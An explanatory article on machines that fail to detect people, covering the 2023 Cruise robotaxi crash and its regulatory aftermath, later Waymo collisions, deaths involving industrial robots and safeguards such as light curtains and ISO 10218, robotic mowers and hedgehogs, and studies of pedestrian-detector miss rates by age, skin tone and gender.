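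The taxi did not respond until the pedestrian was in its own lane, and she landed there at the last moment when braking could still have prevented the collision. Koopman is correct that the taxi could have avoided her by responding immediately, but it took about half a second. Braking during that half second would still have made the collision less severe.

Exponent's conclusion is sounder for human drivers. Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver in the taxi's position who saw the Nissan hit her would have started braking between 0.9 seconds before the taxi's impact and just after it, so only the quickest would have stopped in time.

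Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, a sign that a human driver might have missed. The planning software checked each path against the taxi's own route and found no conflict. It did not consider collisions between other road users, or where such a collision might throw one of them.

Some Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect more, using phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that other people's accidents are a normal part of driving and that a robotaxi must respond sensibly to nearly all of them. He also points out that Californian law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the taxi had more than doubled its speed with a pedestrian in its lane.

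Braking whenever the predicted paths of two other road users cross would cause many needless stops, since drivers routinely approach pedestrians and then give way. Easing off would be much less disruptive. Braking after a crash in the next lane would cause almost no needless stops, because a taxi rarely encounters one. The taxi's camera recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but the taxi held its speed for the next second and then accelerated slightly.

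### What the recall changed

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and recalled its software in November. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, covers 950 driverless systems. Cruise traced the defect to the part of the software that detects collisions and picks a response, and said the fault could arise after the taxi hits a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path. It updated that part and said that with the update the taxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, but did not explain how the new software would reach that decision.

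The recall addressed the dragging but not the earlier failures. An updated taxi could still have lost track of the woman, failed to react to the Nissan hitting her, and run over her with its front wheel. It would then have stayed where it was, sparing her the injuries she suffered over the next seven seconds.

A broader remedy would be for the software to keep a pedestrian it has lost track of in its model of the scene until there was evidence that they had gone. Doing this all the time would cause constant false alarms, because people often disappear into doorways and behind vans, and taxis would wait for pedestrians who had left. After a collision, however, there is a high chance that a missing pedestrian is under or against the car. Moving could kill them, while staying still blocks a lane for a while. Cruise had some reason to care about blocked lanes, since its cars had already caused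 friction with the city by congesting roads and getting in the way of emergency crews, but the expected harm from blocking a lane is much smaller than that from driving with someone underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that with the old software a collision carrying a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent. Either the company was somewhat unlucky or it underestimated the risk, and one collision is not enough to tell which.

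The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department found that the taxi had increased the risk to the woman by pulling over with her underneath, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. The department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, in the report that Cruise released, found that staff had played or tried to play the full video, probably with a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then.

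Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million because its first two written crash reports omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the California Public Utilities Commission also fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days. Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

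NHTSA had meanwhile been investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case after Cruise had shut down, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these involved a collision, and three of the five involved an injury. The car "took avoiding action" in all five. Quinn Emanuel had described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in Cruise's five million miles, so the two counts may cover different vehicles or periods.

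A report that a car took "avoiding action" is weak evidence that it had recognised a person. In the October crash, the taxi braked and steered a quarter of a second before the impact, but it was responding to the space being occupied, and half a second earlier it had been accelerating.

### Two Waymo collisions in 2026

The same caution applies to a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, braked but hit a child who had stepped into the street. Because it braked, the car had evidently detected something in front of it, so it did not miss the child completely. But braking alone does not show whether the software had classified the child as a person.

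The car's log could show when the software first detected the child, what label it gave the child and how soon the car braked. If the sensors had a clear view of the child on the pavement, late braking would suggest that the software failed to predict that the child might step out. If a parked vehicle hid the child until the last moment, better classification would not have helped, and the car could only have protected the child by driving slowly past places where a child might be hidden.

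The collision in Dallas in August 2026 resembles the San Francisco crash more closely. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police said that an SUV heading south hit a man who had entered Maple Avenue at around 11:30 on a Friday night. They said he fell into the northbound lane, where a Waymo car hit him. He later died in hospital. The police called these findings preliminary.

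Waymo gave a different version of the contact, telling CBS News that the man struck the left rear of its car, and that the car had detected him in advance and slowed to about 5 mph. This is the company's own account of data that it holds. If it is accurate, the software did not miss him and, unlike Cruise's, slowed before a person from the next lane reached the car. An impact at the left rear would also mean that the front of the car had already passed him, and by then the software could do little except stop.

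Both versions leave out important details. "In advance" could mean that the software was tracking the man before the SUV hit him, or that it first detected him as he fell. Tracking him through the SUV's impact would have been harder, and Cruise's software failed at that kind of tracking. Neither version covers whether the Waymo car moved after the contact, which matters because a car that pulls over can injure a man lying beside its rear wheel. On the evidence so far, neither the Dallas collision nor the Santa Monica one can be counted as a failure to register a person.

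### How often robotaxis crash

The newest independent comparison found that Waymo's robotaxis had about 65 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and is reported in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). Waymo itself claims 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Some critics want more testing before anyone relies on either number. Engadget also notes that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their launch in Austin, Texas.

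In San Francisco and, according to police, in Dallas, a human driver hit the victim first. The number of crashes per mile reflects the benefit of robotaxis not starting such collisions. It shows much less about how they respond to someone whom another driver has thrown in front of them, because such events are too rare to affect the total much. If Cruise's estimate for its own defect is roughly right, a fault of this kind might occur once in 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault is rarer than that, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a single case.

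## The 2023 packing-plant death in South Korea and machines with no category for a person

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man in his forties at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong, a county in South Korea's South Gyeongsang province. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one's sensor. The plant used the robot to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. Its arm pressed his face and chest against a conveyor belt, and he died in hospital.

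News outlets around the world reported the death as a case of mistaken identity. The next day, police told reporters they believed the sensor had recognised the worker as a box, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried a similar account from the Yonhap news agency. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also describes the death as a failure to tell a man from boxes.

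By 9 November the police were giving a different explanation. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the local station, said the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes and did not use AI. A second officer, who was not authorised to speak to the press, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The officer said the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm.

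In the first explanation the sensor responded to the man's body, and in the second it responded correctly to the box he was carrying. The police also said that human error was a likelier cause than a fault in the machine, though they were still looking for defects. They made all these statements within two days of the death, before they had finished investigating. The sensor may well have been unreliable. The man was preparing for a test run that had been due on 6 November, and Sarkar (2023), in *South Korea robot crushes man to death*, reported that problems with the sensor had delayed it by two days.

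Neither explanation shows that the robot mistook a person for a box, because a machine can only do that if it can represent both. The police description suggests that the robot in Goseong had no label for a person, whereas Uber's software had one for pedestrians but failed to apply it to Elaine Herzberg.

### Sensors that only report that something is there

The news reports do not specify the type of sensor. A common type on packing lines shines a beam of light across the conveyor and detects whether anything blocks it. The robot's program treats a blocked beam as the arrival of a box, because its engineers expected nothing else to be there. A hand, a dropped jacket and a box of peppers all produce the same signal. Some robots use cameras to measure a box's size and position, but a camera system that searches only for boxes also has no category for a person.

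A death at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia shows how this can kill someone. WorkSafe, the state's workplace safety regulator, reported in *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) that a machine operator accidentally activated the light sensor of a robot palletiser, a machine that stacks goods on pallets. The arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers where it picked up its loads. He had entered the fenced area while the power was on, and the fence had a gap that people could squeeze through without setting off any safety device.

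Both men count as missed persons, since neither machine detected a person. But a better classifier would be a roundabout way to protect people in their position, because factories have a much older method that does not require the machine to recognise anybody.

### Treating anything that enters as a person

Under this method, engineers mark out the space the robot can reach and make the robot stop if anything enters that space. The simplest barrier is a fence with an interlocked gate, which cuts power to the robot's motion when someone opens it. Where workers need frequent access, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. This is a row of parallel light beams that stops the machine when something blocks one of them. Laser scanners do the same job across an area of floor.

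A light curtain can use much the same technology as the sensor that detects a box arriving at a robot, but blocking the curtain makes the robot stop rather than move. The safety system in effect sets its decision threshold close to zero and treats every intrusion as a person.

A threshold that low works for a factory robot, but not for a car on a public road, because engineers control the space around the robot. They keep the floor inside the fence clear, so nearly anything that crosses the boundary is a person. A false alarm only stops the robot, whereas a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. Palletising robots complicate this because full pallets have to leave the enclosure. Engineers often suspend the light curtain briefly while a pallet passes, using extra sensors arranged so that a walking person is unlikely to trigger them in the same pattern. This brings back a crude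 form of classification, which could miss someone.

False alarms still interrupt production, which gives factories a reason to tolerate a broken or disabled guard. In March 2025 a press at a Japanese car-parts factory severed a 52-year-old worker's right hand. Labour inspectors later referred the company to prosecutors on suspicion of keeping the press in use while its light-beam safety device was broken, according to *労働安全衛生法違反の疑いで書類送検* (2025), a notice from the Handa labour inspection office (半田労働基準監督署). A broken light-beam device protects workers only if its failure also stops the machine.

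### Speed and separation monitoring

Fences do not suit robots that work beside people. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes traditional industrial robots, which cages separate from workers, from newer ones that share the workers' space. For the newer robots, engineers can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person or object, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small.

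The minimum distance S is the sum of everything that could close the gap before the robot comes to rest:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

v_h is the speed at which a person approaches, and v_r is the robot's speed towards them. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensors detect it, and Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

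Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops 0.3 seconds later, with C at 0.2 metres and Z at 0.1. Unless the system measures the person's speed, engineers normally assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The person could cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.15 while braking. The total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres. The robot must begin to stop if anything comes closer than that.

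If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes at the same rate, the minimum distance falls to about 0.61 metres. Robots can therefore keep working near people by slowing down as people get closer. Uber's software lacked this graded response for objects it couldn't identify.

The calculation gives the same distance for anything that enters the zone, whether a trolley or a person, but it assumes that people move at 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop, and could reach the arm while it was still moving.

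### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for companies that install them. The International Organization for Standardization revised both parts in 2025, for the first time since 2011. The new edition includes rules for robots that share space with people, such as speed and separation monitoring, which were previously in a separate technical specification. It is more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be, and it adds cybersecurity requirements. It also applies the word "collaborative" to the way a factory uses a robot instead of to the robot itself, since an arm that is safe to work beside when it carries foam may be dangerous when it carries a blade.

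The standard does not require a robot to tell people from objects. Much of the protection comes from controlling when the robot may move. After a safety stop, for example, it must not start again just because the light curtain is clear. Someone has to reset it deliberately from outside the guarded space, where they can see that nobody is inside. If the whole space isn't visible from there, the installer needs another safeguard, such as sensors that cover it.

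### Why testing and maintenance are the weak point

A light curtain across an entrance detects people as they pass through it. Once someone is inside, the beams are clear again, and the machine can't detect that person without other sensors. Similarly, the software in Cruise's taxi treated the space under the car as empty when a woman was lying there. In a factory, the person who presses the reset button has to check that no one is inside.

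In September 2026 a worker in the same county as the pepper plant died after that check failed. According to NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), which cites a disclosure by the food company Ottogi, two men entered the work area of a palletising robot at an affiliate's factory to inspect a fault. One came out, believed the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The other was still inside, tidying goods on the pallet, 이 (2026) reported in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

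The labour ministry found that nobody had locked or tagged the machine, according to 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*. The dead man usually drove a forklift, and investigators were still examining why he was helping to inspect a robot. Lockout requires each worker to switch off the power and padlock the switch before going in. The machine cannot start until every worker has come out and removed their own lock. The padlock in effect records that a person is inside, without relying on a sensor or a colleague's memory.

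Lockout is harder to use for testing a sensor, since the worker may need the power on. The simplest way to test a sensor that detects boxes is to put a box in front of it, which also signals the arm to move. The man at the pepper plant may have been doing this when he approached the robot with a box, though the police did not say so. A Korean case study, *재해사례연구 기계분야*, describes a similar death in 2002, in which a worker went between two presses to check a proximity switch without cutting the main power. A robot that moved parts between the presses started suddenly and hit his head. The study recommended lockout, a fence with an interlocked gate, and leaving such checks to experienced staff.

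For work that does require power, ISO 10218 provides a manual mode. This mode normally limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, and the worker holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or squeeze too hard. At that speed an arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre, which gives the worker some chance to get clear. These measures protect the person holding the switch, but only in manual mode. The news reports do not establish whether the robot at the pepper plant had such a mode or was in it.

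Deaths during maintenance are common enough to appear in national figures. Sarkar cites an American study that counted at least 41 deaths involving industrial robots between 1992 and 2017 and found that many of the people hit by robots were hit during maintenance. In South Korea, industrial robots killed or injured 355 people between 2011 and 2020, of whom 29 died, according to Asia Business Daily. Guards keep people and robots apart during ordinary work, but maintenance often requires bringing them together. The figures from both countries don't show that maintenance is more dangerous per hour than ordinary work, because they don't include how long people spent on each.

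### Robotic lawn mowers and hedgehogs

Presence sensing removes the need to decide whether something is a person, but designers still have to decide how small or light an object the sensors must detect. Robotic lawn mowers can fail to detect bystanders below that limit. Many models turn away when a sensor registers that the mower's body has hit something, such as a tree or a garden chair. The blades sit under a cover, set back from the edge, which helps keep them away from people's feet.

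A hedgehog is small enough for some mowers to ride over, and it tends to curl up when threatened instead of running away. Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models of robotic mower on hedgehogs that were already dead. All 18 had to touch an animal to detect it, and none detected dependent young weighing less than 200 grams even on contact. Some models badly damaged the bodies, while others consistently left them undamaged.

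In a second study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2024), Rasmussen and colleagues tested 19 models and again found that all but one detected hedgehogs only by touching them. Larger animals were less likely to be injured, and height mattered most, which fits the idea that an animal is safest when it is too tall to go under the cover. In the first study, mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive did less harm, but in the second, the technical features tested made no measurable difference. The tests used dead hedgehogs, which can't flee or change position, so the results show what a mower does to an animal that stays put, not how often mowers injure hedgehogs in gardens.

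The designers built the mowers to respond to objects that push back hard enough, and a young hedgehog does not, so the mowers failed to detect hedgehogs rather than mistaking them for something else. The designers were in effect choosing which bystanders to protect, even if they did not think of it that way, and the differences between models show that other choices were possible. A more sensitive mower would also turn away from fallen apples and thick tufts of grass, but this would only leave a few patches of lawn uncut. By the reasoning behind the decision threshold, when false alarms do so little harm, a mower should turn away from almost anything, provided its designer counts harm to a hedgehog at all. Even without better sensors, owners can avoid most encounters by running the mower only during the day, since hedgehogs are active mainly at night.

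## Which pedestrians detectors miss: tests by age, skin tone, gender and clothing

A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in a camera image and draws a box around each one. It can miss children because they are small. Researchers test detectors on street images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and count how many each detector misses. If they also label the pedestrians by age, gender or skin tone, they can compare how often it misses people in each group.

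Studies most consistently find that detectors miss children more often than adults. The evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often is much weaker than news reports suggested, and the best-known figure for it disappeared when the researchers revised their paper.

### How researchers score a detector

To decide whether a detector has found somebody, researchers compare its box with the one an annotator drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover between them. The result, called intersection over union, is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they do not touch. By the usual rule, the detector has found the person if the result is above 0.5. The miss rate is the share of marked people it did not find:

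miss rate = 1 − found ÷ (found + missed)

Suppose an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the person counts as found. For a smaller or more distant person with a box 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, the same 10-pixel error gives an overlap of 500 ÷ 1,500, or 0.33, and the person counts as missed. The rule is harder to satisfy for small figures, and a detector may have drawn an imprecise box around some of the people counted as missed.

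Miss rates also depend on the decision threshold, the confidence score below which researchers ignore a box. A low threshold produces more false alarms, which comparisons between groups usually leave out. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, explain that when an image contains people from several groups, it is unclear which group a false detection belongs to.

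A gap of 20 points between children and adults means that for every 100 people in each group, the detector misses 20 more children. The cause may be something other than age. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of people near the camera and 50 per cent of people far away, regardless of age. If three quarters of the children and a quarter of the adults are far away, it will miss 40 per cent of the children and 20 per cent of the adults. Distance is then a confounder, something that differs between the groups and affects the result. The people the detector misses are in the same danger whatever the cause, but engineers need to know the cause to fix the problem.

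### Skin tone in the Berkeley driving images

The debate about skin tone began with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). The study used BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It divided pedestrians into lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6) groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which rates how skin reacts to sunlight.

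Three online workers labelled each pedestrian in the training images, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. The researchers themselves labelled the smaller validation set, which they used for their main tests. They excluded anyone whose box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels (roughly 65 by 155), because annotators often disagreed about smaller figures. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation set.

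Wilson and colleagues tested eight versions of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. They measured average precision instead of the miss rate. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and average precision combines it across all confidence thresholds, so it reflects both misses and false alarms. It also depends on how much a box must overlap the labelled person to count as correct.

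| Overlap required | Lighter skin, everyone | Darker skin, everyone | Lighter skin, nobody partly hidden | Darker skin, nobody partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Average from 0.5 to 0.95 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 |

The headline gap of about five points comes from the last row. It did not shrink when the researchers removed people who were partly hidden, so crowded scenes do not seem to explain it. They also compared day and night with a detector trained on the driving images. By day it scored 57.2 for lighter-skinned people and 54.6 for darker-skinned people. At night it scored 43.3 and 50.8 respectively, but the night images included only 15 people with darker skin.

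The gap depends heavily on how much overlap the researchers required between the detector's box and the labelled one. At 0.5, the level that most miss-rate studies use, the gap is 0.6 points with everyone included and 0.1 when partly hidden pedestrians are excluded. The detectors found darker-skinned pedestrians about as well as lighter-skinned ones but placed the boxes around them less accurately. A badly placed box could distort a car's estimate of someone's position, but it is much less dangerous than failing to detect them.

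The sample was also too small to establish a five-point gap. Wilson and colleagues calculated that with 100 people, their estimate for the darker-skinned group could be off by as much as 17 points, and that they would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a five-point gap. All eight versions did worse on the darker-skinned group, but the researchers scored them on the same 100 people, so the eight results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers also found a similar gap in the larger training set and at different stages of training, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

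Differences in how annotators drew the boxes might also matter. The eight versions were trained on MS COCO, a collection of general photographs in which a person's box usually leaves out an umbrella or suitcase, while the boxes in the driving images often include them. Any difference in what the two groups were carrying could therefore change how well the predicted boxes matched the annotated ones, and the researchers did not test for this.

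### Children

Evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults predates tests of modern deep-learning detectors. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to an older set of images and tested the 24 best methods on a leading pedestrian benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults. On average they also did worse with one gender than the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

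*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of newer detectors. It used 8,311 images from four sets: CityPersons, separate day and night sets from EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled the age and gender of people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them, and a third person settled disagreements. This produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels. For skin tone, Li and colleagues used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K, and the number of people in each group exactly matches Wilson and colleagues' training set.

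They tested eight detectors. Four were general detectors, which also find cars and other objects, and four were designed specifically for pedestrians. These are the miss rates, in per cent, with an overlap of more than 0.5 counting as a detection:

| Detector | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64 | 42.47 | 9.78 | 10.50 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
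| RetinaNet | 14.36 | 44.33 | 10.72 | 12.59 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24 | 26.06 | 3.80 | 4.13 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12 | 26.57 | 3.87 | 4.16 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.62 | 53.47 | 30.86 | 32.90 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.74 | 50.42 | 33.49 | 35.25 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.58 | 46.53 | 29.76 | 30.97 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.69 | 61.25 | 40.28 | 41.62 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
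| Average | 23.75 | 43.89 | 20.32 | 21.52 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults in every set of images. Li and colleagues found the difference statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The average miss rates, 43.89 per cent for children and 23.75 per cent for adults, are high partly because the four pedestrian detectors did badly. The best detectors missed far fewer people of all ages, but the ratio between their miss rates for children and adults was larger. Cascade R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them 1.4 times as often.

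The sample included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but that is enough to establish the overall gap. Cascade R-CNN missed 157 of the children, or 26.57 per cent, and by an ordinary estimate of sampling error its true rate is probably within four points of that. The figures for children in particular conditions are much less certain. Li and colleagues report that the gap grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, but their percentages imply that only 71 of the children were in night images. With so few, the night miss rate could be off by about 11 points in either direction, so the three-point change may be due to chance. Their figures for rain appear to rest on about 20 children.

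Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size. Children tended to have smaller boxes than adults, and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes than detected ones. Small figures contain less information and, as the earlier example shows, are harder to match under the overlap rule. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so their results do not show whether anything besides size was involved. A detector could also be worse at recognising children because their heads are larger in proportion to their bodies, or because it was trained on images with few children.

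### Women at night

By day, the detectors missed 17.24 per cent of men and 17.32 per cent of women. By night, they missed 33.20 per cent of men and 36.57 per cent of women. All eight missed a larger share of women than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. Li and colleagues found that the gap grew as image contrast fell.

They did not establish a cause. Women are shorter on average, but they are shorter by day too, when there was almost no gap. Clothing is a plausible explanation, since dark or unusually shaped clothes may matter more in poor light, but the images had no clothing labels. The annotators also labelled gender for about 4,000 fewer people than age, and those left out were probably harder to see, so the gender results describe people who were relatively easy to see.

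### The skin-tone figure that disappeared

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, the first version of a paper by Li and colleagues, reported in 2023 that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. News outlets repeated the figure. In the later version, detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often, and the paper reports no significant difference on average.

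Both versions include a table of miss rates in dry weather, which makes it possible to see where the change came from.

| Detector | Lighter skin, first version | Darker skin, first version | Lighter skin, later version | Darker skin, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50 | 33.68 | 4.19 | 3.47 |
| RetinaNet | 8.77 | 33.16 | 6.56 | 3.81 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74 | 2.95 | 4.59 | 2.60 |
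| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04 | 2.78 | 3.93 | 2.60 |
| ALFNet | 34.66 | 36.98 | 34.90 | 36.92 |
| CSP | 52.90 | 57.12 | 53.05 | 57.02 |
| MGAN | 44.48 | 47.92 | 44.68 | 47.83 |
| PRNet | 51.59 | 52.95 | 51.99 | 52.86 |
| Average | 26.08 | 33.44 | 25.49 | 25.89 |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all the change. Each missed about a third of darker-skinned people in the first version and fewer than 4 per cent in the later one. The average gap for the other six detectors fell only from 1.2 points to 1.1.

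The tables do not show why the results for YOLOX and RetinaNet changed. Li and colleagues may have switched to different versions, since the miss rates for lighter-skinned people also fell. But a better detector would be unlikely to cut misses by about 30 points for darker-skinned people and two points for lighter-skinned people. The two programs are also separate, but they had almost the same high miss rate for darker-skinned people, while two other general detectors had rates of about 3 per cent. The researchers seem more likely to have made an error in processing or scoring the results for both programs, for instance because the output for some images was missing.

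The first version presented the pattern as a weakness of one-stage detectors, such as YOLOX and RetinaNet, which find and classify objects in a single step. The later figures don't support that conclusion, but the later version's introduction still refers to significant bias by skin tone shortly before reporting the gap of 0.44 points. Pathiraja and colleagues cited the first version's conclusion in 2024.

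In the revised results, all four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, and simple significance tests on the published figures suggest that three of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by up to 3.4 points. The average is near zero because the differences run in opposite directions, and they are small next to the age gap.

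The age gap survived the revision. In dry weather, it was 21.95 points in the first version and 21.28 in the later one.

### Separating the person from the scene

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a detection gap reflects the people or their surroundings by comparing images that differ in only one respect. Pathiraja and colleagues tried this on real photographs and then in a simulator, using DETR, a detector built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The photographs came from FACET, a collection of 32,000 images in which reviewers had labelled people's skin tone on a ten-point scale.

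With all the photographs included, DETR did best with the lightest skin and worst with the darkest. Lighter-skinned people generally kept an advantage when the researchers used 1,000 images for each skin tone. When they then removed every image showing people of more than one skin tone, the detector did better with darker-skinned people on every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The researchers suggest that in mixed scenes the detector may distribute its boxes and confidence unevenly between people. Removing those images may also have changed the kinds of scenes in the test, for instance by excluding crowds, so the last result is not necessarily more accurate than the earlier ones.

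The CARLA simulator let researchers keep the town the same and fill it with one type of pedestrian at a time. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector did worse with child-sized bodies. In clear weather, its average recall (the share of people found, averaged over several overlap rules) differed by as much as 9.45 points between body sizes. In the thickest fog, the difference was 4.95 points, but only because the detector did worse with everybody.

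The difference in detection between body sizes disappeared for pedestrians close to the car, which supports the explanation based on size in the image. The simulator is less informative about skin tone because its pedestrians had only their faces and hands exposed, and the researchers had only one character for each skin tone. They also could not vary clothing while keeping the person the same.

Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) developed *ICON²*, a method for finding confounders in existing images without retraining the detector. For each possible confounder, such as how much of a person is hidden, they measure how well the detector does at each level and how common each level is in each group. From this they predict how large a gap between groups the confounder alone would produce. Starting with the confounder that has the largest predicted gap, they compare groups only within the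 same level, for example only fully visible people, and check whether the actual gap shrinks.

They applied it to BDD100K images from New York, grouped by the median income of the neighbourhood. The detector's average precision for pedestrians was 38.6 in low-income areas and 29.7 in high-income areas. For cars, it was higher in high-income areas, at 53.2 against 48.7. The method ranked how much of a person is hidden as the most likely confounder for pedestrians, and the size of the car in the image as the most likely for cars. Without this step, an engineer might respond to the pedestrian gap by collecting more images from high-income neighbourhoods, when the detector may need more training on partly hidden people.

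### Posture, wheelchairs and walkers

Differences other than age, gender and skin tone may affect detection more. Most street images prepare a detector to avoid adults who are standing or walking. The woman whom the Cruise taxi dragged was first on a car's roof and then on the road, and Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle. Researchers have begun to study such differences. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), for example, analyses detection by pose and by how much of a person is hidden.

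In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, canes and walkers outdoors. They sorted people into nine categories, including a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person using a walker to rest. When one person pushes another in a wheelchair, the group, the pusher and the person seated each get a label. The researchers tested seven detectors and three tracking programs on the images. YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN did best, and the trackers differed little.

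These detailed labels could help a car predict how someone will move. Somebody resting on a walker may stay still, and a wheelchair user may take a different route from someone on foot. But ranking detectors on these images does not measure how often an ordinary pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users in traffic. To measure that, researchers would need to test detectors not trained on such images and compare how often they miss wheelchair users and people on foot at the same distance.

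### Reflective clothing

Road workers, cyclists and people walking at night wear reflective clothing so that drivers will notice them. In track tests published in 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that this clothing can make a car's automatic emergency braking less likely to detect them.

The institute drove three small SUVs, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark. It varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, some of which were black and some of which had reflective strips like those on road workers' uniforms. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of the runs, and the reflective strips made them less likely to slow down. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run.

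These tests used complete production cars with their own sensors and braking software, so they are closer to real danger than a score on still images. But they covered only three models and used a dummy instead of people. The results do not show which part of the Honda and Mazda systems failed. Bright strips might break up the outline of a body so the software no longer classifies it as a person, or they might dazzle the camera. The software might also have detected something, but with too little confidence to trigger braking.

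The Subaru's results show that a braking system can still work when a pedestrian wears reflective clothing. Choosing what to wear is still awkward, because reflective strips help human drivers but can defeat some braking systems, and a pedestrian cannot tell which system an approaching car has.

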